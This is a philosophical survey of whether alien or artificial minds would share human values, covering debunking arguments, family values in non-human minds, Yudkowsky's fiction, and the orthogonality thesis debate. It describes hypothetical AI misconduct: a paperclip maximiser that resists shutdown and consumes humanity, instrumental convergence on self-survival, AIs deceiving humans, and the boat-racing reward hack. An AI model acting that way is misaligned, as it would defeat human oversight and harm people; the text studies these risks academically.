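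However, a mind free of our biases may still be unable to discover moral truths. A designed mind's values also have causes, which may have nothing to do with whether those values are true. Dale and Saad point out that an AI trained to take debunking arguments seriously might question any attempt to give it human values. It would know that humans had helped to choose its values, that natural selection had shaped the humans, and that people often influence one another's values in ways that don't track the truth. Its designers would be rather like whoever made the baobab pill. If the inhabitants of Darwin's hive trained a machine on their own literature, it might defend the killing of drones more skilfully than any of them could.

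The designers could instead tell the machine to work out the true moral theory and follow it. Dale and Saad reply that if evolution undermines all our values, it also undermines our judgement that this is the right instruction. They consider debunking arguments this sweeping the least plausible, since rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up most of what we believe.

Narrower arguments can also go wrong. An AI might learn to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from our tribal instincts, and then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad suggest this second step might be a mistake. If so, the AI couldn't discover it just by asking where the two beliefs came from, because they have the same kind of origin.

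For safety, Dale and Saad would rather AI systems changed their values too little than too much in response to such arguments. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which might include a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. It could act only when most or all of its members agreed. This might well prevent one clever argument from causing a disaster. But the members' agreement would be weak evidence of moral truth if they had all learned from human writing.

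An engineer can test a machine's vision by showing it objects whose shapes she already knows. To test its moral judgement the same way, she would need to know some right answers, and Street would ask how she came to believe them.

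## Sex, romance and child-rearing in minds unlike ours

The bees in Darwin's example have different family duties from ours because they reproduce differently. Sex, romance and child-rearing depend even more directly on how a creature reproduces. It helps to know why any creature cares about these things before asking whether some other mind would discover that they are good.

### What each concern needs

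Biologists define sex as recombination, in which an offspring gets a mixture of genes from two parents. Sex slows reproduction. Suppose a female that reproduces alone leaves two daughters, while one that needs a mate leaves a daughter and a son. In the tenth generation, the first will have 1,024 female descendants and the second will have one. Yet only about one animal species in a thousand reproduces entirely without sex. The usual explanations are that recombination brings together useful mutations that arose in different families, and that parasites adapt less easily to offspring that differ from their parents. Both explanations apply to creatures that can't redesign their own young.

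Recombination doesn't require desire. The split-gill fungus has more than 20,000 mating types, and almost any two can mate, yet it presumably feels nothing. Desire is useful to animals that have to find and choose mates.

Parental care evolves when the young do much better with help. A female cod lays several million eggs and looks after none of them. According to the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, a human child needs about 13 million calories before it can feed itself, as much as an adult on 2,000 a day would eat in nearly 18 years.

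The pair bond, a lasting attachment between mates, is the nearest thing to romance that biologists can count. Roughly 90% of bird species form pairs. Among mammals the figure is about 9%, according to a 2013 survey of some 2,500 species by the zoologists Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock. One likely reason is that a male bird can keep eggs warm and bring food, whereas only a female mammal makes milk, so young mammals usually lose less when their father leaves. But the need for two parents can't be the whole explanation. Lukas and Clutton-Brock concluded that mammal fathers began to help only after pairs had formed, and that pairs formed where females lived too far apart for a male to keep rivals away from more than one.

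Prairie voles form lasting pairs, but closely related meadow voles don't. Even among birds that live in pairs, genetic tests show that about 11% of chicks, on average, have a father outside the pair. An intelligent alien that evolved would quite probably have some form of recombination, and its young would probably need help while they learned. But it could easily have no pair bond, unless Wielenberg is right that moral judgement depends on one.

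### Minds that copy themselves

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes software agents that could make exact copies of themselves, swap memories and download skills. He suggests that a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of lasting persons.

An agent that can copy itself doesn't need a mate to reproduce. Its copies already know everything it knows, so they don't need one parent to raise them, let alone two. Even if the first such mind took 20 years to educate, it could then make a million copies, which would average out to about ten and a half minutes of education per copy.

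Some of the conditions behind human romance and child-rearing could also arise among artificial minds. If two agents built a third by combining parts of their designs, and couldn't predict the result, they would have a reason to choose their partners carefully. But they might choose without romance, as a company chooses a supplier, and use forty partners at once. If each new agent had to learn about the world by itself, it might need someone to look after it. Whether these conditions arise depends on how a society makes new minds, and artificial minds could be made in different ways.

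Copies might also be very loyal to one another. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a genetically identical relative whenever the help adds more to the relative's reproduction than it takes away from the helper's. If agents competed to make copies of themselves, those that would readily sacrifice themselves for a duplicate might win out. Loyalty to a near-identical copy would still differ from a parent's love, which has to cope with a child who turns out to be very different from the parent.

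Bostrom draws a similar contrast between aliens and artificial minds. He wouldn't be very surprised if a random intelligent alien had motives related to food, injury, disease, reproduction or protecting its offspring. A social alien might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He makes one large exception, for a machine made by copying a human brain in detail. It might inherit the wish for a lover or a child, although the copying could corrupt its values.

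### Three levels

Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, on old science-fiction magazines whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a woman who attracted them would also attract an insect. An insect might have sexual desires, but they would probably be for other insects.

We can describe our concerns with sex, romance and child-rearing in the specific terms used on the magazine covers, or more generally. The most general description of each doesn't mention reproduction.

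| Concern | General good | Evolved form | Human detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Shared pleasure and closeness | Desire for a mate | Attraction to human faces and bodies |
| Romance | Attachment to a particular other | Pair bond | Courtship, jealousy, weddings |
| Child-rearing | Helping a new mind to flourish | Protecting dependent offspring | Carrying a baby, bedtime stories |
| **Minds that could share it** | Any that can care about another individual (and, for sex, feel pleasure) | Species that reproduce in the relevant way | Humans, and minds that inherit or learn human tastes |

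The match claim is most plausible in the first column and almost certainly false in the last. But we learn little from agreement in the first column, because attachment to a particular other describes both a gangster who would die for his brother and a stalker. People who hope that the universe values love usually have something more specific in mind.

### Is the general good the objective one?

A realist might say that evolution supplied the human details and that only the general good is objective. Philosophers who try to explain why love is reasonable give this view some support.

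Kant worried that sexual desire leads us to treat a person as a thing, but the American philosopher David Velleman uses Kant's idea that persons are ends in themselves to explain love. In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), he argues that loving someone means being aware of their value as a person in a way that makes us drop our emotional defences. This value doesn't depend on having a body, so the bodiless mind could deserve love and, if it had emotional defences to drop, could feel it. Velleman's theory gives romance no special place, because it separates love from the wish for someone's company. He points out that we can love relatives we can't bear to be with.

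Velleman's theory also doesn't require anyone to love. He thinks we must respect every person, and that love is a further, optional response to the same value. On his view, a mind could respect everyone without loving anyone and be making no mistake. The theory has more trouble explaining parents' love for their newborn babies, which few people's love for anyone exceeds, because newborns can't yet reason.

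Niko Kolodny argues instead, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), that a father's reason for loving his daughter is that she is his daughter. This explains how he can love her as a newborn, and why he doesn't love the girl next door in the same way, though she is just as much a person. The bodiless mind has no daughter, so it has no such reason and hasn't overlooked anything. But if Kolodny is right, it would have the same kind of reason as soon as it had the right kind of relationship with somebody. He still has to say which relationships warrant love. A racist may feel a bond with everyone of his own race, and a mind new to human affairs would need some way of telling that bond from a father's.

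Minds that copy themselves also make it harder to say who is in the relationship. Suppose the bodiless mind has had a friend for fifty years, and this morning the friend made a thousand exact duplicates of itself, all of which remember the fifty years. If the friendship passes to every duplicate, the mind now has a thousand and one old friends. If it stays with the original, the mind must care which one that is, though it can't tell by talking to them. Humans have never faced this problem. In Bostrom's soup, where agents swap memories and rewrite their personalities, there may be no lasting individual to be attached to.

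In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the Oxford legal philosopher John Finnis named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks we can see that each is worth having for its own sake without inferring this from facts about human nature. He considered adding procreation but included it under life instead. The urges to mate and to look after a child are different instincts from self-preservation, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that each corresponds to a separate good. He later added marriage, which he restricts to a man and a woman.

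A sexless mind could accept most of the basic goods on Finnis's first list, but it would find it much harder to see marriage, which he added years later, as a basic good. That delay is odd if the goods are self-evident, and many people who agree with him about friendship reject his view of who can marry. A value that seems self-evident to a philosopher may be one that any mind could recognize or one he grew up with, and he can't easily tell which.

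### Good for one kind of creature

Finnis also says that his goods are good for human beings, given human nature. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson take this idea much further.

Thompson noticed that a sentence like "The mayfly breeds before it dies" can be true even if most mayflies die before breeding. It describes the mayfly's form of life, meaning how things go for a mayfly when nothing goes wrong, and so gives us a standard for judging individual mayflies. Foot applied this idea to people in *Natural Goodness* (2001). On her view, a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, and a parent who feels nothing for their children is defective in the same sense, because human children need years of care. A cod that abandons her eggs isn't defective, because her young don't need that care. Foot didn't think everyone ought to have children, since a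 human life contains other goods that can justify staying childless.

On this view, "parental love is good in human beings" is objectively true, and an alien could discover it by studying us. But the standard applies only to humans. In Darwin's hive, a worker who spared her brothers would be defective. A mind that redesigned itself every week might have no form of life, and then Foot's method would give it no standard.

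A mind can therefore recognise that parental love is good for humans without valuing it in its own life. People often do something similar. A woman who wants no children herself may think that parental love is one of the best things in her sister's life, and support it by babysitting every Friday. People can also recognise a good without supporting it. A biologist may know that it is good for a Pacific salmon to fight its way upstream, spawn and die, but not mind whether any particular salmon succeeds.

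If every possible mind ended up like the biologist, they would all agree on a truth about human parents, but those parents could expect no help from any of them. If they were like the aunt, parents would have what they need, even though no other mind wanted a child of its own. It matters most to us whether these minds would care about us, and they could do so without having any of our family feelings.

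Caring about a creature may not mean supporting whatever counts as good for its kind. If a form of life requires its members to do something terrible to one another, an outsider who perfectly understands that form of life may still want to stop them.

### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky says he wrote the story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate some points about metaethics. In it, a human spaceship investigates an exploding star and meets two alien species there.

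In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the humans learn that one of the species, which they call the Babyeaters, eats nearly all its children. A parent may have a hundred, and one survives. By the time they are eaten, the children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they run away and protest as the adults catch them. Their parents love them, but the Babyeaters think overcoming this love is the noblest thing anyone can do. They have the technology to have only one child each, but choose not to use it.

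A psychologist on the ship works out how this could have evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as fish do. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept the whole tribe's young together in pens. Each parent gained by putting more young in the pen, but there was never enough food, and the tribe raised more healthy adults if it culled some of the young. So the adults punished anyone who hid a child or spared their own. Honour, friendship and loyalty later developed from the emotions behind this practice. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and they write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy".

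Yudkowsky gives his aliens much more of a history than Ruse gives the Andromedans, which partly meets Kracher's demand. The history may not be realistic. A reader objected that natural selection would more easily have produced parents who fed only their own young, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed aliens who ate babies and made up the explanation afterwards. The story is therefore no evidence that such creatures exist, and is more useful as a test of what we would accept as a match.

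The Babyeaters do fairly well on the general goods in the table. They love their children, keep faith with their friends and admire self-sacrifice, and they would probably agree with most of Finnis's list. They also have a better record than ours on war, which they gave up soon after adopting the scientific method, though only after the side that accepted science had killed everyone who didn't. But they don't rank a child's life above the winnowing, so the children still die despite the other values the Babyeaters share with us. Two species can share the same values and still find each other monstrous because they rank them differently.

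A crew member wonders whether they could convince the Babyeaters that eating their young is wrong. The officer responsible for the crew's sanity doubts it. The story supports him, since the Babyeaters are excellent reasoners who have thought about the practice for centuries. In their own science fiction, wise old aliens explain that no species could become intelligent and cooperative without it.

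A realist has a better reply than the story gives her, which is that the Babyeater children disagree with the practice. They are intelligent and have heard the arguments for it, and they still scream. For every adult who approves, about ninety-nine others died before they could grow up and have a say, so the agreement among adults is very poor evidence of what Babyeaters think when nothing distorts their judgement. This doesn't show that the survivors would ever change their minds, but it gives the humans an objection that doesn't rest only on human taste.

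### The Super Happy People

The other species call themselves the Super Happy People. They pass on memories and skills in the same way as genes, so they teach one another by having sex, and giving birth is their greatest pleasure. They also feel whatever they believe others feel, so they find the suffering of the Babyeaters' children unbearable. They find humans unbearable too, because we let our children suffer pain, embarrassment and unhappy love affairs when we could presumably stop it.

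The Super Happy People propose a compromise. The Babyeaters would have to change so that they eat their young before the young become conscious, and humans would have to give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Super Happy People would acquire a sense of humour and learn to create art that humans find pleasing. To give the Babyeaters something they value as well, both humans and the Super Happy People would have extra infants and eat them before the infants become conscious.

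This species is closer to us than the Babyeaters are in nearly every way. They are kind, they keep their promises, and they value sex and children. They resemble the hedonist who would replace ordinary lives with uniform bliss, except that they are willing to bargain. Yet they would remove the risk of heartbreak, which many people think belongs to love. Someone who can't be hurt by another person's indifference has less at stake in being loved by that person. Romance might survive without this risk and simply be better, as childbirth is better with an anaesthetic. Or what survived might be a general friendliness, with no special attachment to anyone.

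Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the offer. In the other, the crew destroy a star to cut the human worlds off from both species, although fifteen billion people live around it and there isn't time to evacuate them all. His readers disagreed about which was better. Some would have taken the offer at once, some preferred the Babyeaters, and one thought pain was too useful as a warning to give up. If humans who have read the same arguments can't agree on how much of the human detail is worth keeping, it would be surprising for every other kind of mind to agree with us.

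### How much is partial overlap worth?

Other minds might share only some of our values. In the essay *Value is Fragile*, also from 2009, Yudkowsky argues that a future lacking just one important human value might be worth almost nothing.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels it has found the perfect lover when nobody is there. A third makes real discoveries and helps real friends but has no conscious experience, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

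He doesn't think a mind would correct such a gap by becoming more intelligent. Boredom makes us look for something better, but an intelligent mind could do that without getting bored. It could explore for as long as exploring is worthwhile, then settle on the best option it has found and repeat it forever. He thinks evolution happened to give us a liking for novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he argues that even this preference is a human one, and that such a galaxy would come about only if some mind wanted it.

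Whether he is right depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a good future needs ten things, and some mind would provide nine of them perfectly and the tenth not at all. Its future is 90% as good as the best one if we add the ten together, but worth nothing if we multiply them. If the mind instead got each of the ten 80% right, adding would give 80% and multiplying about 11%. The philosopher William MacAskill also considers value as a product of factors in *Better Futures* (2025).

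Some values seem to multiply, so that if one is missing, the others are worth little or nothing. If nobody is conscious, for example, it is hard to see what a love affair contributes. Other values don't seem essential in this way. A civilisation of sexless friends who never raised children would lack much that we care about, but their friendships and discoveries would still be worth having. Yudkowsky himself claims only that more than one value is essential, not that all are. Sex, romance and child-rearing, at least in their evolved forms, are probably not essential, so a mind without them might still produce a very good future. It would be much worse for a mind to lack the general good of caring about others.

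Carlsmith points out that fragility is a separate question from convergence. Fragility is about what happens if minds have slightly different values after reflecting, and one of them then shapes the future. If a wide range of minds reached exactly the same values, it wouldn't matter how fragile those values were. If their values differed somewhat but were robust, each mind could live quite happily in a world that another had made. The danger comes when minds still have different values after reflection and small differences matter a great deal.

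He also suspects that small differences matter mainly when someone pursues a value to an extreme. Suppose one father wants his children to be happy and another wants his children to smile. They might act the same way for years, because children smile when they are happy. But if they could redesign their children's faces, the second father could give his children permanent smiles even if they were miserable. If the fathers had only ordinary powers, or showed ordinary restraint, the difference might never be noticed. If small differences are as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, they are also dangerous between people, and two neighbours who reflected for a thousand years might each dread living in the other's ideal world.

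In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave rough odds for futures that aliens might shape, which he called unstable guesses. He supposed that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves by building an AI that doesn't share their aims. If humans somehow never built a superintelligence, he gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us and a 30% chance that an AI of alien origin would. In either case, somebody else's values would decide our future. He gave a 20% chance that we would keep control of our part of the universe.

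Soares thinks a random alien species would probably produce a much worse future than humans would, but a much better one than an AI that didn't share its makers' aims. He expects aliens to do better than the AI because they would come from a process more like the one that produced us. He imagines ant-queens who would gladly lay their eggs in our corpses but might also care about their young in a way that faintly resembles the way we care about ours. He would want humans to be friendly to them even if they never felt anything for us.

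His estimates depend heavily on consciousness. If his ideas about it aren't badly mistaken, he thinks the chance that many advanced species are conscious is between 25% and 33%. But he also gives a 25% chance that his ideas are badly mistaken, and doesn't say what he would expect in that case, so the overall chance could be from about 19% to 50%. He explains only part of his reasoning, and someone who thinks that any complicated mind is conscious would give a much higher figure.

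He guesses that the most common kind of alien would feel nothing but would do things with its galaxies that we would find worthwhile. A hedonist would reply that a galaxy in which nobody feels anything has no value, however interesting its inhabitants are. So two people could agree completely about what the aliens were like and still disagree about how good their future was.

Soares adds that overlap with human values can make outcomes worse as well as better. Aliens who care about conscious beings might treat them wonderfully or torment them, whereas a mind with no interest in consciousness would have no particular reason to do either. The Babyeaters hold their terrible ceremony because they love their children and admire anyone who can overcome that love. Bostrom's sand-counting machine on Boracay might kill a child who was in its way, but it would have no reason to raise children in order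 to eat most of them.

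## The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

The paperclip maximiser is similar to the sand-counting machine but more famous. Suppose engineers give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it becomes far more intelligent than any human. It notices that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could use, so it turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people. Goertzel would call this goal stupid. Bostrom thinks a mind could have such a goal and still be cleverer than all of us. His orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for doubting that very intelligent minds would end up with good values.

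### What the thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. There are a few exceptions. For example, a mind with very low intelligence may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

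Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Many philosophers mean more than this by "reason". Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning his surgeries so that the painful ones fall on Tuesdays.

*Superintelligence 9* sets out the objection to the orthogonality thesis that some true beliefs may motivate anyone who holds them. If more intelligent minds have more true beliefs, a superintelligence would acquire these too, and they would give it some goals and rule out others. David Hume's theory of motivation would block this objection, because it holds that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, the belief that a child is drowning moves only someone who already wants the child to live, or wants something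 else that saving her would bring.

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. A belief might motivate someone and still lose to a stronger desire, as when a smoker believes he ought to stop, feels some pull to do so, and lights another cigarette. A mind might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that motivate in this way. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires. Bostrom needs only one of these possibilities, though the last is hard to assess without knowing how such a mind would work.

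He adds that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and everyone who fully understands them has to act on them. A machine might be brilliant at planning but lack some other faculty needed to fully understand those facts. This makes the thesis very hard to refute, because any faculty that led a mind to morality could count as something other than intelligence. Defining intelligence this narrowly is reasonable if we want to predict what a machine will do, but it leaves open how many intelligent minds would also have the other faculty.

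### One planner and two goals

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to show how someone could construct such minds. He set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need years to check what they were. He argued that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

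A simple example is a robot planning three hours of work in a workshop. In each hour it can make 100 paperclips, cook 20 meals or repair the power supply. The first repair triples what the robot can produce in every later hour, and further repairs have no effect. This gives 27 possible plans. The robot predicts how many paperclips and meals each plan would produce, scores each prediction, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

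If the score is the number of paperclips, the robot repairs the power supply and then makes paperclips for two hours, which gives 600. Making paperclips from the start would give only 300. If one line of the program is changed so that the score is the number of meals, the robot repairs the power supply and then cooks 120 meals. It compares the same 27 plans and makes the same predictions, so it is exactly as good at planning as before. It would plan equally well if the score were the number of people left hungry.

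Both versions of the robot begin with the repair. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, which means that minds with very different final goals will want some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, as means to those goals. Someone who watched only the first hour might conclude that the two versions shared a value.

We could give the robot a far better model of the world and let it compare billions of plans without changing the line of code that sets the score. Armstrong says his thesis would be trivially true of AIs with this design. But he recognises that many minds, including human beings and neural networks, don't have this design. If a neural network has a goal, it is somewhere among billions of numbers, and nobody can replace it by editing one line.

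He therefore offers other arguments. Suppose we had an oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision we ask it about. We could connect it to a less intelligent AI that always asked which action would produce the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must also say the oracle is impossible, although every superintelligence needs the oracle's predictive ability to plan its own actions.

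A critic might answer that the oracle could have its own values and refuse to help, as a good doctor would refuse to tell a poisoner the lethal dose. Armstrong would then need a way to separate the oracle's knowledge from its values. This may be difficult, but it would be surprising if it were impossible, since a medical textbook contains much of the doctor's knowledge without her values.

Armstrong also points out that if all superintelligences had to converge on the same values, even designers who knew about this tendency and tried every trick they could think of to keep a machine immoral would fail. He finds this very unlikely, and repeats an online commenter's question about how strong a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Looking more moves ahead doesn't make a chess computer any more charitable, but the question is a weaker objection to convergence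 among minds that have read about hunger and can ask whether chess is worth playing.

### Possible, likely and easy

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong's thesis is easy to misread. He seems to mean that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, but his wording suggests that a highly intelligent mind is about equally likely to have any motivation. A motivation can be possible but very unlikely, just as pianos with the low notes on the right exist but are rare.

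Armstrong's arguments support only the claim about possibility. He says that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, which will probably aim at a small part of the space of goals. He also argues mainly against people who think that all superintelligences designed by humans would converge. If 95 out of every 100 came to value the relief of suffering, Armstrong would be right that they wouldn't all converge, but someone who had hoped for convergence would have little reason to be disappointed.

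Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that people who knew how to build an intelligent AI could easily give it a goal of their choice. He does think it would be easier to make an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human values. He wrote that in 2012, before engineers began training AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. It is now fairly easy to make a system that can discuss fairness, but much harder to know what, if anything, the system is trying to achieve.

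Of the five claims in the chain from realism to human values, the orthogonality thesis mainly threatens the motivation claim. The thesis is compatible with there being objective values and with a clever mind discovering them. A paperclip maximiser might write a better book on ethics than Parfit did and still care only about making paperclips. If so, knowing the objective values doesn't move every mind to pursue them. The breadth claim is safer because it is about many minds, so one possible exception doesn't refute it.

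### What moral realism needs

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that moral realism would defeat the orthogonality thesis only if three conditions held. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and knowing it must compel such an agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He remarks how benign such a world would be, since any matter that became intelligent enough would be bound to strive for the good.

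The table shows how confident two people might be in each condition, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The figures are only illustrations.

| Condition | Doubter | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|
| There is an objectively true morality | 60% | 85% |
| Any sufficiently intelligent mind would learn it | 50% | 90% |
| Knowing it would compel such a mind to act on it | 10% | 70% |
| **All three** | **3%** | **about 54%** |

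The sympathiser is quite confident of each condition, but she should think it only slightly more likely than not that all three hold. The last condition matters most to their disagreement. If she adopted only the doubter's figure for realism, her overall probability would fall to about 38%. If she adopted only his figure for motivation, it would fall to about 8%. People who reject the orthogonality thesis often focus on defending moral realism, but they could strengthen their case more by defending the claim that moral knowledge compels action.

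The survey of metaethicists that Dung cites is a poor source for these figures. Multiplying its shares for realism and internalism gives about 27%, but probably fewer metaethicists than that hold both views, and most internalists don't think that moral judgement compels anyone to act.

Even if all three conditions held, the true morality might not suit us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true. A superintelligence acting on it would rearrange matter to maximise pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best arrangement, so we would all die. If each person in the table gave a 40% chance that the true morality would leave room for human lives, the totals would fall to about 1% and 21%.

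Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and devote the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. A hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure. But if hedonism were true, a machine that had to do whatever was best would devote the Milky Way to pleasure too, so we could choose this compromise only if the Tall Order were false.

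There are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, supposes that a mind's final goal may change as the mind develops, and asks which goals the mind could settle on. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on almost any goal, whereas the Tall Order allows only one. But there might be a few dozen such goals, and a mind's starting point would then determine which one it reached, so a small difference at the start could lead to a very different goal. Many minds with similar starting points would still converge, but the goals of different groups could be very different.

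### Whether a superintelligence would see what is worthwhile

Many people reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that paperclips aren't worth making. A superintelligence would have to know calculus and would understand why nobody can be a married bachelor. If moral truths are also necessary truths that reason can discover, it would be odd for a superintelligence to learn all the others and miss these. We can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who denies evolution and is right about everything else, and nobody expects greater intelligence to leave a gap of that kind.

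However, someone who denies evolution will make false predictions, for example about how bacteria respond to antibiotics. Any mind that wants to achieve something has a reason to correct beliefs that lead to false predictions. A bad final goal needn't make any prediction false, since the machine correctly expects its actions to produce paperclips.

A realist can reply that much of higher mathematics doesn't help anyone make predictions either, and people discovered it anyway. This is a good answer to doubts about whether a machine would discover truths about value, but a machine that discovered that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't might still not care. Parfit thought that the man who ignores future Tuesdays was irrational, but he didn't think the man was missing any facts or was bad at logic, so the example gives us no reason to expect that more intelligence would cure him.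 Someone who insists that a superintelligence would be rational in Parfit's sense is assuming what they need to prove.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a more practical objection. He says that if intelligence and goals are independent in practice, we can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. But education could improve most people without giving any of them a new final goal. A boy who steals may stop when he learns how much it upsets his victims, because he already cares about them a little. A man who doesn't care at all might learn only which victims are likely to call the police. Aaronson also finds it strange that a machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

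### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two ways. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to achieve a given goal. General intelligence, the kind humans have, includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they think that only a machine with general intelligence could escape our control, and that such a machine could also reconsider its goals.

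To outwit us, a chess program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off. It would then be thinking about much more than the chessboard. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there and not go on to consider whether winning at chess matters. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide to lose because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

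Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear superintelligence expect such a machine to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. They apparently don't expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

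Häggström replies that the machine could consider any of these thoughts, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. More intelligence would make the machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise that doesn't affect the game isn't better than breaking it, and the machine would be right to reject the claim that it is.

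A realist will say that "better" doesn't mean that. Häggström recognises this and tries meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal. Suppose one act is worse than another if it violates more of the Ten Commandments. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would be worse in this sense, but it might not care. To make sure it cared, we would need the Tall Order.

The list of thoughts that the machine supposedly can't have also mixes facts with values. One thought is that world domination may involve suffering, and another is that stabbing a person hurts them and so should be avoided. A superintelligence would know that stabbing hurts, since it would plan badly if it didn't, but it might not conclude that it should avoid stabbing people.

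Häggström thinks that a paperclip maximiser that reflected on its goal would nearly always keep it, for the same reason that someone who cares about babies would refuse Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill. He imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the maximiser. The captor offers to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. Otherwise, the captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser changes its goal at once because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

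The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal was never just paperclips, but must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal like paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that a superintelligence can't.

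Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that human beings reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) had already listed our messy motives among four difficulties for the theory he defends, though he found none conclusive. He now suggests that we change our goals because we don't clearly know what we want. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as hunger, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, because hunger strikers have starved to death for a political cause.

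Dung's other answer is better. He thinks many AI systems get their goals from a process separate from their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes it more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. Engineers can use this method with almost any reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The boat kept circling a lagoon, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players did on average. A more skilled program would presumably have scored even more points in the same way.

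The boat could do only one thing, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from just any reward. Müller and Cannon may also be right that we can't learn what minds conclude when they ask whether their goals are worth having by studying a machine that never asks. This matters more for whether minds would converge on the same values than for whether AI is dangerous.

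### Whether ethics comes with general learning

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common root. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the ethical ability without damaging the ability to respond to evidence.

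Part of his evidence comes from psychopaths. Railton cites research finding that they have serious problems with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, though films often portray them as coldly rational. He also appeals to how children learn. An animal searching for food does better with a map of its surroundings that doesn't depend on where it is standing. Similarly, a baby learns to understand other people from their own points of view, because she can't predict them well if she assumes they want and know the same things she does. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes needless harm.

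Railton acknowledges that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but answers that they exploit communities of honest people and couldn't build such a community themselves. He compares self-driving cars that share everything they learn with cars that use their data to gain an advantage over one another. The cars that share would learn to drive safely much sooner.

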